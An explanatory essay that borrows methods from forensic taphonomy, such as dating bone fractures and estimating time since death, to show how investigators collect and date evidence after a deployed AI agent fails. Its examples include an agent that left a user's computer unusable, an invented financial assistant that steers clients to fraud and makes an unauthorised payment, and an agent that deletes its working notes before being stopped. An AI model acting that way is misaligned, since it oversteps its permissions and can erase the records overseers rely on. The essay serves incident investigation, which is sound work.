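# Forensic taphonomy of a deployed AI system: how the evidence of a failure decays and in what order to collect it

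## What forensic taphonomy studies, and what an AI failure leaves behind

Forensic taphonomy is the study of what happens to human remains between death and discovery. Forensic anthropologists, who do most of this work, examine a skeleton and try to establish which marks date from the death and which came later, from weather, animals, soil or people. An AI system that fails after deployment poses a similar problem for investigators. By the time anyone asks why an assistant paid the wrong account or wiped the wrong folder, some of the evidence has vanished, some has changed, and the rest may sit on machines that belong to different companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a small real example involving an agent, which is an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text. The agent had remote access to a user's computer and made unintended changes that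 left it unusable, and that computer was one of the places an investigator would have had to look.

### From fossils to forensic casework

The Russian palaeontologist Ivan Efremov coined the term "taphonomy" in 1940. EBSCO's reference article gives its original sense as the "laws of burial". According to Ubelaker's 1997 review, *Taphonomic Applications in Forensic Anthropology*, Efremov meant the study of how organic remains pass from the living world into rock. Palaeontologists wanted to understand how fossils form. Archaeologists took the subject up later because they had to know whether a groove on a bone came from a stone tool or a hoof. Ubelaker describes experiments in which trampling left marks that could not always be distinguished from tool cuts, even under a microscope. Trampling could also obscure real cuts. At a natural sinkhole in South Dakota, the bones of 34 mammoths had spiral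 fractures, which archaeologists have often attributed to humans, but the animals died more than 20,000 years ago, well before people lived in the area.

Forensic scientists adopted these methods in earnest from the 1980s. Ubelaker writes that forensic taphonomy has come to cover every event that affects the remains between death and discovery, including things that only humans do to their dead, such as embalming and cremation. Ubelaker names four uses: estimating the time since death, reconstructing the surroundings in which the remains lay, putting later events in order, and telling foul play from other alterations. *Taphonomic Observations in the Postmortem Interval* (2013), a guideline from the Scientific Working Group for Forensic Anthropology (SWGANTH), gives similar aims. It sorts the agents of change into non-living ones (sun, frost, water, acid soil), living ones (scavengers, insects,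 roots) and human ones, which include accidental damage by the people who dig up the remains.

Even experienced examiners have misjudged time since death. The anthropologist William Bass examined remains in a recently disturbed grave and found well-preserved soft tissue, clothing and a strong odour. He at first suspected that someone had put a recent body into an old grave. The dead man was the one named on the tombstone, buried 113 years before in a cast-iron coffin. In the tropics, by contrast, scavengers and heat can reduce an exposed body to a skeleton in 14 days. An examiner can tell little about time since death from the condition of remains without also knowing where they lay, and SWGANTH treats an estimate that ignores the surroundings as unacceptable practice.

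A mistake can do the most harm when investigators are separating human acts from natural processes. Ubelaker describes the case of a young woman who went missing in 1975 and whose remains were found in a disused cistern in 1984. Investigators had found signs of a fire in the basement of the house where she was last seen, and they suspected that her killers had tried to burn the body. Fungus had blackened a thigh bone in the damp, dark cistern, and because they already suspected burning, they mistook the discolouration for charring. The skeleton did show evidence of violence elsewhere. An acid-like substance had eaten away much of the face, and Ubelaker judged the damage too severe and too localised for any natural process. SWGANTH lists interpreting taphonomic change as trauma among its unacceptable practices. An investigator of an AI failure can make the equivalent error by mistaking the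 effects of a routine clean-up job for sabotage.

### Surviving remains are a biased sample

What survives is not a fair sample of what once existed. When workers moved a historic cemetery in South Dakota, they found some of the dead reduced to unrecognisable fragments and others mummified and well preserved. A researcher who studied only the well-preserved bodies would be studying people whose soil and coffins happened to preserve them. Presumably not every family could afford a cast-iron coffin, so such a sample might lean towards the rich without anyone intending it.

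A line of arithmetic makes the point exact. Suppose events of kind A happened $N_A$ times and events of kind B happened $N_B$ times, and that a fraction $s_A$ of the first and $s_B$ of the second left a trace that still exists. The ratio of surviving traces is then

$$\frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{N_A}{N_B} \times \frac{s_A}{s_B}$$

Suppose an agent sent 100 emails and read 100 files, and that traces of 90 emails survive but of only 10 file reads. The record then shows nine emails for every read, though the agent did both equally often. Counting the traces more carefully will not help, because the record alone cannot separate how often an action occurred from how often its traces survived. The survival fractions have to come from somewhere else, usually from watching a known case decay. Two researchers whom Ubelaker cites observed a dead cow in Somerset, England, for seven and a half years. Trampling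 and carnivores did the most to pull the skeleton apart and alter it, and the bones eventually acquired grooves much like those that human tools leave. Such observations are reference data, meaning data from a known system used as a standard for interpreting an unknown one.

For software, the bias starts earlier, with the choice of what to record. Under Locard's principle in forensic science, physical contact between objects always transfers some matter and so leaves a trace. CyBOK's *Forensics KA webinar slides*, teaching material from the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, point out that this doesn't hold for computers, where a lasting trace is not inevitable. Such traces exist because engineers decided to have the software write them, seldom with forensics in mind. The survival fraction for a whole class of events can therefore be zero even on a system that has lost no data, because no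 program ever recorded them.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

The evidence of an AI failure comes from the model and the software and hardware that run it. The model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has fixed. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training or at release. Serving software loads the weights, accepts and schedules requests, and sends back the output. The calculation runs on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, whose memory temporarily holds the intermediate values. These include the key-value cache (KV cache), which stores earlier results so the system doesn't have to compute the same text twice.

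The context window is all the input the model has when it produces an output, including the user's message, the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction from whoever runs the service. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which software picks passages to add to that context. Agent software is the ordinary program around the model that assembles the context, reads the output and selects what to run next. A tool call is a piece of model output that the agent software treats as an instruction, for example to execute a command, open a web page or make a payment. Logs are the records these programs write about their own operation. For an agent, the most important log is usually the transcript, which stores a session's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results.

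### One request, from message to reply

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out in detail what each of these parts writes in one system, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. They read its source code, then installed it on a virtual Linux computer and ran a series of actions, saving an image of the whole disk after each one. The approach is the same as with the Somerset cow, but much better controlled. After they filtered out the operating system's background changes, comparing each image with the one before showed which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or altered.

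Suppose a user asks such an assistant on Telegram to email an attached invoice to an accountant. OpenClaw's gateway, a program that runs all the time, receives the message and assigns it to a session. This can leave an entry in the session's metadata, a copy of the invoice in a folder for incoming media, and lines in a runtime log, which OpenClaw keeps in the system's temporary directory, away from its other files.

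Next, the agent software builds the context from material stored in files on the disk: descriptions of the assistant's persona and its user, notes the agent has made before, the earlier conversation, and possibly passages found by searching its memory database. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) counts the assembled context window among the evidence that exists only briefly and that systems rarely save. An investigator may therefore have all the files and still not know which of them the model received, in what order, or in which version.

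The context then commonly travels over the network to a company that hosts the model. The company's serving software may log the request. Its accelerators fill with intermediate values and cache entries, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun also place among the traces that seldom persist. The weights do not change in an ordinary deployment, so they hold no record of the model's decision. A search of the user's disk will not recover anything from inside the accelerators. When people instead run a model on their own computer, the model and the application share one machine. *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) examines the forensic traces of this set-up.

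The model returns some reasoning and a tool call to send the email, and OpenClaw records both in the transcript. It can hold a risky call until a human approves it. Otherwise the gateway runs the tool, and runtime log messages mark the stage. The tool also leaves traces outside the assistant, such as a message in the user's sent folder, a delivery record at the mail provider, or a new timestamp on a file. These traces are valuable because a different program wrote them. The result of the call goes into the transcript and the next context, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a reply for the user. The agent may also write a note to its daily memory file, which can feed into requests long after the session.

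Nearly every step passes through the session transcript, which Gruber and Hilgert rate as the richest trace in the system. They acknowledge that their map of the traces has limits. It covers one version of one program, although they checked their five-part classification against published inventories for two related systems, which suggests that the broad pattern carries over even where file names differ. The more serious limit is that the model's output helps determine which tools run, so the same request may not produce the same traces twice. An investigator can use a catalogue like this to decide where to look and how to read what is there, but it gives much weaker grounds for concluding that a trace should be there and is missing.

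### The two meanings of "AI forensics"

Work of this kind belongs to digital forensics, which CyBOK's *Forensics* (2021) describes in technical terms as reconstructing the sequence of events that led to a computer system's current state. That field is decades old and has its own standards for handling evidence. The label "AI forensics" is newer and has two senses. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that in much of the literature it means using AI to help with forensic work, such as sorting seized files. In the other sense, the one relevant here, the AI system is what is being investigated. Some researchers do both. Walker's doctoral dissertation, *Digital Forensics and AI* (2025), analyses the traces of Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together, and also tests whether language models can write add-ons for forensic tools.

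Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed the second sense as a discipline. They defined it as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Its questions are what events and conditions led to the failure, where it took place, whether malice caused it, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. They divided the evidence into four sources: training (the data, the objective and the practice environment), the hardware and software platform, the surrounding application with its usage logs, and the model, which someone may have swapped or tampered with before it reached the user. They also complained that AI safety researchers and forensic scientists were not working together. Their paper outlined the field without any casework,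 and it came before today's agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still find it useful but note that it has little on serving software, retrieval stores and records of agents' actions.

Two papers from 2026 fill in much of that. Gruber and Hilgert examine a single system in depth. Dehghantanha and Homayoun survey the field more broadly and organise it by what an investigator can access. White-box access includes the weights and training data, grey-box access covers deployment records such as prompts, logs and tool calls, and black-box access is limited to inputs and outputs. They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model. The provider can test whether poisoned training data explains the behaviour.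 An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it can only reach a conclusion with lower confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose an order of volatility, which ranks what to collect first. Nobody has yet tried their framework on a real incident of this size, and they present it partly as a research agenda.

### Whether anyone has used "taphonomy" for digital evidence

About a dozen searches of the web and of preprint archives found only one use of the word "taphonomy" for a digital object, and it comes from archaeologists with no forensic purpose. In *Digital Archaeology and "D" Transforms*, Kansa and Kansa (2021) reply to a colleague who had urged archaeologists to study digital things. They ask in passing what the "taphonomy" of a video file might be once someone has flagged it for copyright violations. They do not answer, and they warn that direct analogies go only so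 far. They do extend an older archaeological scheme, in which Michael Schiffer separated the natural processes that shape a site from the disturbances that people cause. Kansa and Kansa suggest adding a digital group, with examples that run from hard-drive crashes to the options in a drop-down menu, which shape the record before anyone has entered a word. The usage is therefore rare, but a search this small can easily miss other examples in a book chapter or a talk.

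The neighbouring ideas are much better established. *History, Historiography and the Hermeneutics of the Hard Drive* names geology and archaeology among the traditional metaphors of digital forensics. An article from USENIX, the computing association, compares a computer examiner to a medical examiner and speaks of "machine autopsies", and slides by Baggili and Behzadan (2020) for their AI forensics proposal include a page on "the need for autopsy". Fairbanks and Garfinkel, in *Factors Affecting Data Decay*, compare the loss of data to radioactive decay. Spichiger and Adelstein (2025), in *Preserving meaning of evidence from evolving systems*, argue that evidence can decay even when the trace itself is kept, if the system around it keeps changing. Something like decomposition research even exists for devices. In a talk reproduced in Forensic Focus' *Extracting Evidence From Damaged Devices*,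 a researcher from VTO Labs describes phones lying in salt and fresh water for studies meant to run to 20 years.

*Digital Stratigraphy*, a 2018 paper by Casey, is the closest related work. It applies the study of layers, from geology and archaeology, to the way files accumulate on a disk. It never mentions taphonomy but reports the same kind of error as the fungus on the thigh bone. In one case, an analyst found areas of zeroes between the documents on a floppy disk and took them for evidence that someone had wiped files. Experiments with the same operating system and the same version of Microsoft Word produced similar zeroes during normal saving. Casey's remedy, which taphonomists also use, is to reproduce the ordinary process and see what marks it makes.

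Digital forensics reached some of these lessons without drawing on the study of bones, which gives the comparison some support but is also a reason not to claim too much for it. The comparison is a tool that still has to be tested, not an established discipline. It is useful if it leads an investigator to ask a question about a cache or a log that the existing manuals would have missed or raised too late. Where a file doesn't behave like a bone, investigators have to go by how the file works.

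## Telling changes made during the failure from later ones

Forensic anthropologists classify damage to a skeleton as antemortem (before death), perimortem (around the time of death) or postmortem (after death). Perimortem damage attracts the most attention because it may explain the death, whereas a postmortem break may only show that a spade hit the bones during digging. Investigators of an AI failure need to sort changes to the evidence in the same way. A deleted file may be part of the failure if the agent deleted it at the time, but not if an administrator deleted it an hour later while tidying up.

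### Healing, fresh breaks and dry breaks

Healing shows that damage is antemortem, since only living bone repairs itself. In *The face of war*, Nicklisch, Ramsthaler and colleagues (2017) examined 47 soldiers from a mass grave at Lützen, Germany, the site of a battle in 1632. Many of the men had healed injuries from earlier fights, and about three in four had wounds that could have killed them. But healing takes time to show. *State of the art forensic techniques reveal evidence of interpersonal violence*, a study of a fossil human skull, cites work on American Civil War casualties that found bone-resorbing cells active five to seven days after an injury. A bone broken two days before death would probably show no healing, and an anthropologist could easily class the break as perimortem.

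If a bone shows no healing, examiners look at how it broke. Fresh bone contains water, fat and collagen, the protein that makes it flexible, so it bends before it breaks. Dry bone has lost most of these and snaps as soon as the load exceeds its strength. *On the Quina side*, a study of Neanderthal bone tools from a French site, sets out the usual criteria. Fresh breaks tend to be helical, with smooth surfaces that meet the outside of the bone at an acute or obtuse angle. Dry breaks are straight and rough, with an angle close to 90 degrees. But bone dries gradually and unevenly, and many archaeological breaks have features of both kinds.

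Trained people often misjudge whether a bone broke around the time of death or later. In *The difficult task of assessing perimortem and postmortem fractures on the skeleton* (Cappella, Amadasi and colleagues, 2014), two forensic anthropologists labelled 210 fractures of known origin as perimortem, postmortem or dubious, twice in six months. Their error rates were 14.8 to 37 per cent for the perimortem fractures and 5.5 to 14.8 per cent for the postmortem ones. More than 80 per cent of the errors involved trabecular bone, the spongy tissue inside many bones. Results for the skull look better. *Distinction between perimortem and postmortem fractures in human cranial bone* reports 87 per cent accuracy for a decision procedure based on traits such as wavy margins and flaking.

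### Two meanings of "perimortem"

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "perimortem", which has two meanings. *Microcracking pattern in fractured bones* (Winter-Buchwalder, Schwab and colleagues, 2022) explains that forensic anthropologists call a break perimortem if the bone was still fresh when it broke, even if the person had already died. Forensic pathologists use the word for an interval of time around the death, whatever the condition of the bone.

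This matters because bone can take months to dry out. Wieberg and Wescott (2008), in *Estimating the Timing of Long Bone Fractures*, left 60 pig bones outdoors and broke some every 28 days. The breaks made at 28 days were almost indistinguishable from breaks made just before death. Those made between 57 and 113 days often had mixed features, and the bones didn't consistently break like dry ones until 141 days. Maier, Manzella and colleagues (2023), in *Wet Bone Characteristics Persist in Buried Bone after 10 Weeks*, buried deer ribs in boxes of topsoil, broke three each week, and found no significant change in how they broke over the ten weeks. Human bone seems to behave similarly. *Do bone elasticity and postmortem interval affect forensic fractographic analyses?* (2023) describes 37 thigh-bone shafts broken at various intervals after death, and reports that perimortem-type surface features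 still appeared at the equivalent of 60 warm days.

No single cut-off fits all these results. In *Recognition of the Presence of Bone Fractures Through Physicochemical Changes* (2023), Mein, Jones and colleagues left pig ribs on a lawn in Yorkshire and treated them as dry at 60 days, but Maier's buried ribs still broke like fresh ones at that age. Mein and colleagues call the terms ambiguous and note that the surroundings strongly influence how fast a bone dries. A body that someone moved and damaged six weeks after a natural death could therefore look like the victim of a beating.

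### A test of one criterion

Winter-Buchwalder and colleagues looked for a sharper criterion by examining under a microscope whether the hairline cracks near a fracture fall in different places in fresh and dry bone. Dense bone consists largely of osteons, tiny layered cylinders around a central canal, with older "interstitial" bone filling the gaps between them. The fresh group was five broken upper-arm bones from people who had died in vehicle accidents or falls 12 to 24 hours earlier. For the dry group, the team used a 5-kilogram pendulum hammer to break five bones from donors dead for 15 to 20 years. They left a sixth dry bone whole to check whether cutting and polishing caused cracks.

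On average, 44 per cent of the microcracks in each square millimetre of the fresh bones lay inside osteons, compared with 10 per cent in the dry bones. The dry bones also had more cracks in the interstitial areas, with 9.6 per square millimetre compared with 3.9 in the fresh bones. The unbroken bone had only about one crack per square millimetre in total, so the preparation had done little damage.

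The difference is large, but the study compares extremes and includes no bones from the weeks and months when examiners most need help. The counts varied a good deal from square to square, and all the squares came from just five bones in each group. The cleaning may also have confounded the comparison, because the team cooked the fresh bones in hot water and detergent for two to five hours but only brushed the dry ones. A dry control bone can't show what the cooking did to the fresh ones.

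Much the same team then tried to distinguish bones broken in life from bones broken soon after death, while still fresh. For *Osteonal Microcracking Pattern*, Schwab, Galtés and colleagues (2023) broke ten more arm bones within 24 hours of death, five of them under lengthwise compression to imitate the pull of living muscle. The share of cracks inside osteons was 44 per cent in the accident victims, 37 per cent in the compressed bones, 28 per cent in the uncompressed ones and 13 per cent in dry bone. The compressed bones differed significantly from the uncompressed ones, though narrowly (p = 0.034), but not from the accident victims' bones. If larger samples confirm this, examiners could use the anthropologist's evidence about the bone's material to answer the pathologist's question of whether it broke before or after death. The team describes the work as exploratory and advises caution in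 casework.

### A clock definition and a state definition for AI failures

The same choice arises with software. Under a clock definition, a change would be perimortem if it happened within, say, ten minutes of the harm. Under a state definition, it would be perimortem if it happened while the conditions that produced the failure still held. Those conditions, here called the "incident state", are the process, context, configuration and model version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cover nearly the same set in their call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They want investigators to be able to prove that the model they examine is the one that caused the harm. A series of such records would also show when any of those parts changed.

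The clock definition is easy to apply. Two people with the same logs will get the same answer, and an on-call engineer can use it before anyone knows the cause. But the length of the window is hard to choose, since ten minutes has no better basis than an hour. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They list as an open question how much activity a system needs to log before and after an incident. They also argue that an agent's incident is a trajectory of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, in which case there may be no single moment to count from. And a fixed window includes everything else that ran in those minutes, such as a scheduled backup.

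The state definition ties a change to its possible causes. If the agent's process had already ended, that process did not make the change. One objection is that the definition is partly circular, because an investigator needs some idea of what produced the failure before deciding what belongs to the incident state. It is sensible to start with every component that could have contributed and drop components as the evidence rules them out. Observing the state is a harder problem. An anthropologist can often tell from a break whether the bone was fresh, because fresh bone holds moisture and breaks differently from dry bone. But an edit to a file leaves the same contents whether an agent made it during the failure or an administrator made it a week later. The investigator has to establish from other records whether the incident state still held, and those records may be missing or held by the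 provider.

### Why each trace needs its own label

The parts of an incident state rarely all end at the same time. Suppose an administrator loosens a permission on 1 March, which allows a company's assistant to pay the wrong account on 10 March at 14:02:07. An operator stops the assistant at 14:02:50, but nobody corrects the permission until 24 March.

| Part of the incident state | In force from | In force until | Traces to judge against it |
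|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 10 March, 14:01:40 | 10 March, 14:02:50 | Transcript of the session |
| Process | 10 March, 09:00:00 | 10 March, 14:02:50 | Runtime log, temporary files |
| Model version | 20 February | 17 March | Provider's version records |
| Configuration | 1 March | 24 March | Configuration file and its backups |

An edit to the runtime log on 12 March is postmortem, because the process that wrote the log ended two days earlier. An edit to the configuration file on the same day is perimortem if it leaves the loose permission in place, because the fault could still cause a second wrong payment. We therefore can't say whether 12 March falls during or after the failure for the system as a whole. Bone also dries unevenly across a skeleton, but the perimortem period varies far more within a software system, from seconds to weeks.

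The rule can be written compactly. If part $k$ of the incident state was in force from $a_k$ to $b_k$, a change at time $t$ to a trace of that part is perimortem when

$$a_k \le t \le b_k$$

A change made at time $t$ is antemortem if $t$ is earlier than $a_k$ and postmortem if $t$ is later than $b_k$. If a trace depends on several parts, as a transcript depends on both the process and the context, its perimortem period ends when the first of those parts ends.

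Antemortem changes, those made before the failure, can leave evidence similar to healing in bone. If the assistant wrote a false note into its memory in February and a dozen later sessions read it and acted on it, the records of those sessions show that the system kept working after the change. A note written seconds before the failure has no such records, just as a bone broken two days before death has no callus.

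### Six hard cases

The two definitions can label the same change differently within seconds of an emergency stop. In OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, the transcript records each tool call and its result as a pair with a shared identifier, and separate events mark the start and end of each run. A forced stop would probably leave a call without a result or a run without an end, although a crash could leave the same gap. If a restart script then deletes some temporary files, a ten-minute window labels both the incomplete transcript and the missing files perimortem. The state definition sets the boundary at the stop, so it separates the script's changes from the agent's.

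When an agent deletes its own files during the harmful run, both definitions give the deletion the same label, but neither shows why the agent did it. OpenClaw's agent deletes one of its own start-up files as a normal part of setup. The software also keeps a register of subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts for smaller tasks. It may remove an entry as soon as the helper finishes or, by default, 60 minutes after creating the entry. If an entry disappeared an hour after a failure, the removal would fall outside a ten-minute window, and an investigator might suspect a cover-up when the software had only followed its settings.

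A summary made mid-task is hard to classify for a different reason. Agent software can replace the earlier part of a long context with a summary while the process keeps running, and OpenClaw marks where this happens in the transcript. Suppose the assistant makes the wrong payment and the software summarises the context a minute later. If the agent then writes a note explaining the payment, it is working from the summary rather than the original context, so the note deserves less weight than reasoning recorded before the payment. If the summary came before the payment, it is part of the incident state, because the model acted on it, and it may have left out a warning. Classifying changes by a clock window would give both summaries the same label.

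A rollback, in which an operator restores an earlier configuration or version, ends one part of the incident state at a definite moment. The clock definition would count a prompt rollback as part of the failure and a late one as aftermath. Restored files can keep their old dates, which makes a postmortem change look like an antemortem one. If an operator brings the faulty version back the next day, perhaps to test it, that part of the incident state is in force again. Unlike a corpse, the system then has a perimortem period with two separate stretches.

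Sometimes the provider replaces the model without telling anyone. This ends part of the incident state, but the company that uses the model can't see it. OpenClaw records model changes in mid-session, but presumably only those made in its own settings, so it would have no entry if the provider swapped the model behind an unchanged name. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of the financial assistant, the regulator has only transcripts and reported version names, and learns later that the model has already changed. The state definition still gives the right answer in principle, but the regulator can't apply it without the provider's dates. The clock definition is easy to apply here, but the regulator can't use it to determine which model was running.

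In that same case, the harm builds up over several weeks before the unauthorised transaction. Counting only ten minutes either side of the transaction would leave out nearly all the bad advice that clients received. The state definition covers the whole period but labels almost everything perimortem, so investigators must divide the period by session and component to learn anything from the label. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted in small steps, so old records may already be gone.

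The clock definition is good enough for a first decision about what to save, when speed matters more than accuracy. The state definition is better for interpreting what was saved in most of these cases. It has no advantage when an agent deletes its own files during the harmful run, because both definitions then produce the same label, and it may not produce one at all after a silent update. Cappella's anthropologists could answer "dubious", and investigators of AI failures need the same option when they can't establish when part of the incident state ended.

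### Markers that date a change

OpenClaw keeps backups of its configuration file, each recording the time of the last change and the software version that made it. Gruber and Hilgert suggest using the latest backup dated before the event to approximate the settings in force at the time, and comparing successive backups to see what changed.

Investigators can use identifiers to link a change to a process. In OpenClaw, a session identifier covers a conversation, which may be long, and a run identifier covers one execution within it. The runtime log and the transcript use the same identifiers for tool calls, so an investigator can match a line in one to an entry in the other. But the log entries that list the tools available to the model have no session identifier. Investigators have to match them to a session by finding the closest times, which becomes guesswork if two sessions started at about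 the same time.

Parent-child links can be used to order entries without a clock. Entries in an OpenClaw transcript carry their own identifier and their parent's, and a child cannot be older than its parent. Similar links connect an agent to its subagents. The links between agents also matter for assigning blame, because the main agent's instructions appear in a subagent's transcript under the role "user", and an investigator who missed the link could attribute them to a person.

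A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file changes it. One hash can show that a file has stayed the same since the hash was computed, but it can't show what happened before then. Hashes from two different times can narrow down when a file changed. If the assistant's memory file had one hash at noon on 10 March and a different one at noon on 11 March, the file changed between those times.

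Timestamps from independent machines, such as the one in a bank's record of the payment, are a useful check on the rest, especially if the agent couldn't alter them. OpenClaw's transcripts already include some outside timestamps, because Telegram messages can arrive with a header that gives the sender and the time, though only to the minute.

### How clock error reverses an order

Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reporting agent incidents, but give no figures. A clock error of little more than a minute can make a change that happened during the failure appear to come after it, or the reverse.

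In the payment example, suppose the assistant deleted its working notes at 14:02:10, 40 seconds before the operator stopped it at 14:02:50. The operator's console keeps correct time, but the clock on the assistant's machine runs 75 seconds fast, so the machine records the deletion at 14:03:25. The deletion therefore appears to come 35 seconds after the stop. An investigator would conclude that the assistant could not have deleted the notes and might start questioning the operator.

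If $t$ is the true time of an event and $e$ is the error of the clock that recorded it, the recorded time is $r = t + e$. For the deletion (A) and the stop (B),

$$r_A - r_B = (t_A - t_B) + (e_A - e_B) = -40 + 75 = +35 \text{ seconds}$$

Two events are recorded in the wrong order when the difference between their clocks' errors is larger than the true gap between the events and has the opposite sign. Investigators seldom know the errors exactly, but they may be able to put a limit on them. If each clock could be wrong by up to 60 seconds in either direction, the recorded times have to be more than 120 seconds apart to establish which event came first, so a gap of 35 seconds is too small.

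An event that both machines recorded can be used to correct the times. If the assistant's machine logged the arrival of the stop command at 14:04:05 and the console logged the same command at 14:02:50, the assistant's machine was about 75 seconds fast, ignoring the short network delay. Subtracting 75 seconds puts the deletion at 14:02:10, before the stop command. This correction is valid only if the clock error stayed the same between the two events, so a clock reset in between would invalidate it. The identifiers can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the clocks. If the transcript shows the deletion as a tool call with a successful result, under the identifier of the run that the operator stopped, then the assistant deleted the notes before its process ended.

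## How digital traces decay, and where a dead body is a poor model

When the date of a death is unknown, forensic anthropologists estimate it from the condition of the body. Investigators of an AI failure could do something similar with a partly erased log, either to estimate how long ago someone deleted it or to predict how much of it should be left, but only if digital traces disappear in a regular way. Anthropologists have spent decades looking for such regularity in bodies, with mixed success.

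### Scores and degree days

One of the most widely used methods for estimating time since death combines a score for how far the body has decomposed with a running total of the temperatures around it (Megyesi and colleagues, 2005). The examiner scores the head and neck, the trunk and the limbs separately, then adds the three numbers (Franceschetti, Amadasi and colleagues, 2023, *Estimation of Late Postmortem Interval*). This total body score runs from 3, for a completely fresh body, to 35, for one that is all dry bone.

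The temperature total is measured in accumulated degree days. Warmth speeds up the enzymes, bacteria and insects that break a body down, so ten days at 20 °C should do about as much as twenty days at 10 °C. Both count as 200 degree days. For each day, the examiner takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest temperature, and then adds up the days:

$$\text{ADD} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{T_{\max,i} + T_{\min,i}}{2}$$

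Megyesi's team fitted a formula that converts the total body score (TBS) into degree days:

$$\text{ADD} = 10^{\,0.002 \times \text{TBS}^2 + 1.81}$$

For a body with a score of 18, the exponent is 0.002 × 324 + 1.81 = 2.458, which gives about 287 degree days. If the temperature averaged 20 °C, the person died about 14 days before discovery. At 10 °C, the estimate would be about 29 days.

*Not by the Book*, a study of insects on human remains, gives the formula's standard error as 388 degree days, which is more than the estimate itself. At 20 °C, a range of one standard error either side of the estimate would run from the day of discovery to about 34 days earlier.

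### How far the estimates can be trusted

A formula fitted in one place can fail badly in another. In *Inaccuracy of accumulated degree day models for estimating terrestrial post-mortem intervals*, Forbes, Finaughty and colleagues tested one such formula on 16 pig carcasses in Cape Town, in two habitats and in summer and winter. On open ground, the pigs reached a decomposition score of 18 after an average of 195 degree days in summer and 824 in winter. The formula gives 287 degree days for that score. At the region's average winter temperature of 13 °C, 824 degree days is about 63 days and 287 is about 22, so an examiner who relied on the formula in winter would have underestimated the time since death by about six weeks.

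Degree days are supposed to account for the temperature difference between summer and winter, so the gap must come from something else, such as rain or insect activity. Megyesi's team had swapped the dependent and independent variables in their regression. Other researchers published a corrected formula in 2016, but it didn't close the gap. For a score of 18, it gives 201 degree days, which is very close to the summer result but even further from the winter one.

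López-Lázaro and Castillo-Alonso (2024), in *Accuracy of estimating postmortem interval*, pooled 25 studies covering 542 humans and 209 pigs. For humans, the original formula's average error was close to zero. But results varied enormously between studies, so large errors in opposite directions probably cancelled out, and the small average is little help to an examiner with one body. For skeletonised remains, the formula greatly overestimated degree days.

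According to the US National Institute of Justice, Megyesi's team developed the formula from photographs of 68 cases, and in 71 per cent of them the date of death was itself an estimate based on insects. The institute also reports that a later test, on bodies with known dates of death in three ecological zones, did not support the formula's accuracy.

Estimates of time since death also depend on who does the scoring. In *Inter-operator reliability of the total decomposition score (TDS) method*, Bugelli, Strocchi and colleagues (2025) asked 100 forensic specialists, trainees and other professionals to score photographs of six bodies on a related scale from 3 to 18. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.38 for the torso, 0.42 for the face and 0.51 for the limbs. Specialists agreed with one another no better than trainees did. For one person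 who had been dead for 36 days, the raters' scores gave an average estimate of 85 days, with a standard deviation of 46.

That may be an unusually harsh test. The scale's developers had reported kappas of 0.74 to 0.97, but their twelve raters had studied a reference book first, and the bodies were mostly much fresher. *Factors influencing the progression of post-mortem changes between scene and autopsy* (Lanzinger, Verhoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the total body score with high agreement between observers. High agreement doesn't make the resulting estimates accurate, though. In *The applicability of forensic time since death estimation methods for buried bodies*, two examiners gave two buried bodies identical scores, but the degree days they calculated didn't match the real ones.

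The method does little better in casework. Franceschetti, Pradelli and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Accumulated Degree-Days and Entomological Approaches in Post Mortem Interval Estimation*, applied it to 30 people found dead in northern Italy two to ten days after they were last seen alive. The estimate agreed with the other evidence in 40 per cent of cases, was too long in 50 per cent and too short in 10 per cent. Weisensee and Atwell (2024), in *Human Decomposition and Time Since Death*, reviewed 85 studies of human remains from 1993 to 2023 and concluded that casework still lacks methods with known error rates.

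### Overwriting and the half-life of deleted data

Computers lose data in at least three ways, each with its own decay curve. Overwriting is the most like decomposition. When someone deletes a file, the system usually just marks its space as free, and the contents stay until the system happens to write something else in the same place. In a survey of 158 used drives, mostly from eBay, the previous owners had overwritten only 12 of the 129 that still worked. One drive contained 3,722 credit card numbers.

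Suppose that each day's new writing lands on a random 2 per cent of the space that deleted files once occupied. After one day, 98 per cent of the deleted data is left, after two days 98 per cent of that, and so on. Loss of this kind is exponential and has a half-life, $h$, the time in which half of what remains disappears. The share surviving after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A daily loss of 2 per cent corresponds to a half-life of about 34 days.

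Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema measured the half-lives of deleted data on working machines that ran FreeBSD and Linux, two Unix-like operating systems. Venema lists half-lives of 12, 17, 19 and 35 days in *Forensic Discovery*; the 17- and 19-day figures come from two parts of the same machine. The daily loss ranges from about 5.6 per cent for the shortest half-life to about 2 per cent for the longest. Venema also concludes that traces of deleted files can survive for a year or more on a disk in active use. This is compatible with the half-lives because a large disk holds many millions of blocks, and at a half-life of 35 days about 7 deleted blocks in every 10,000 would remain after a year.

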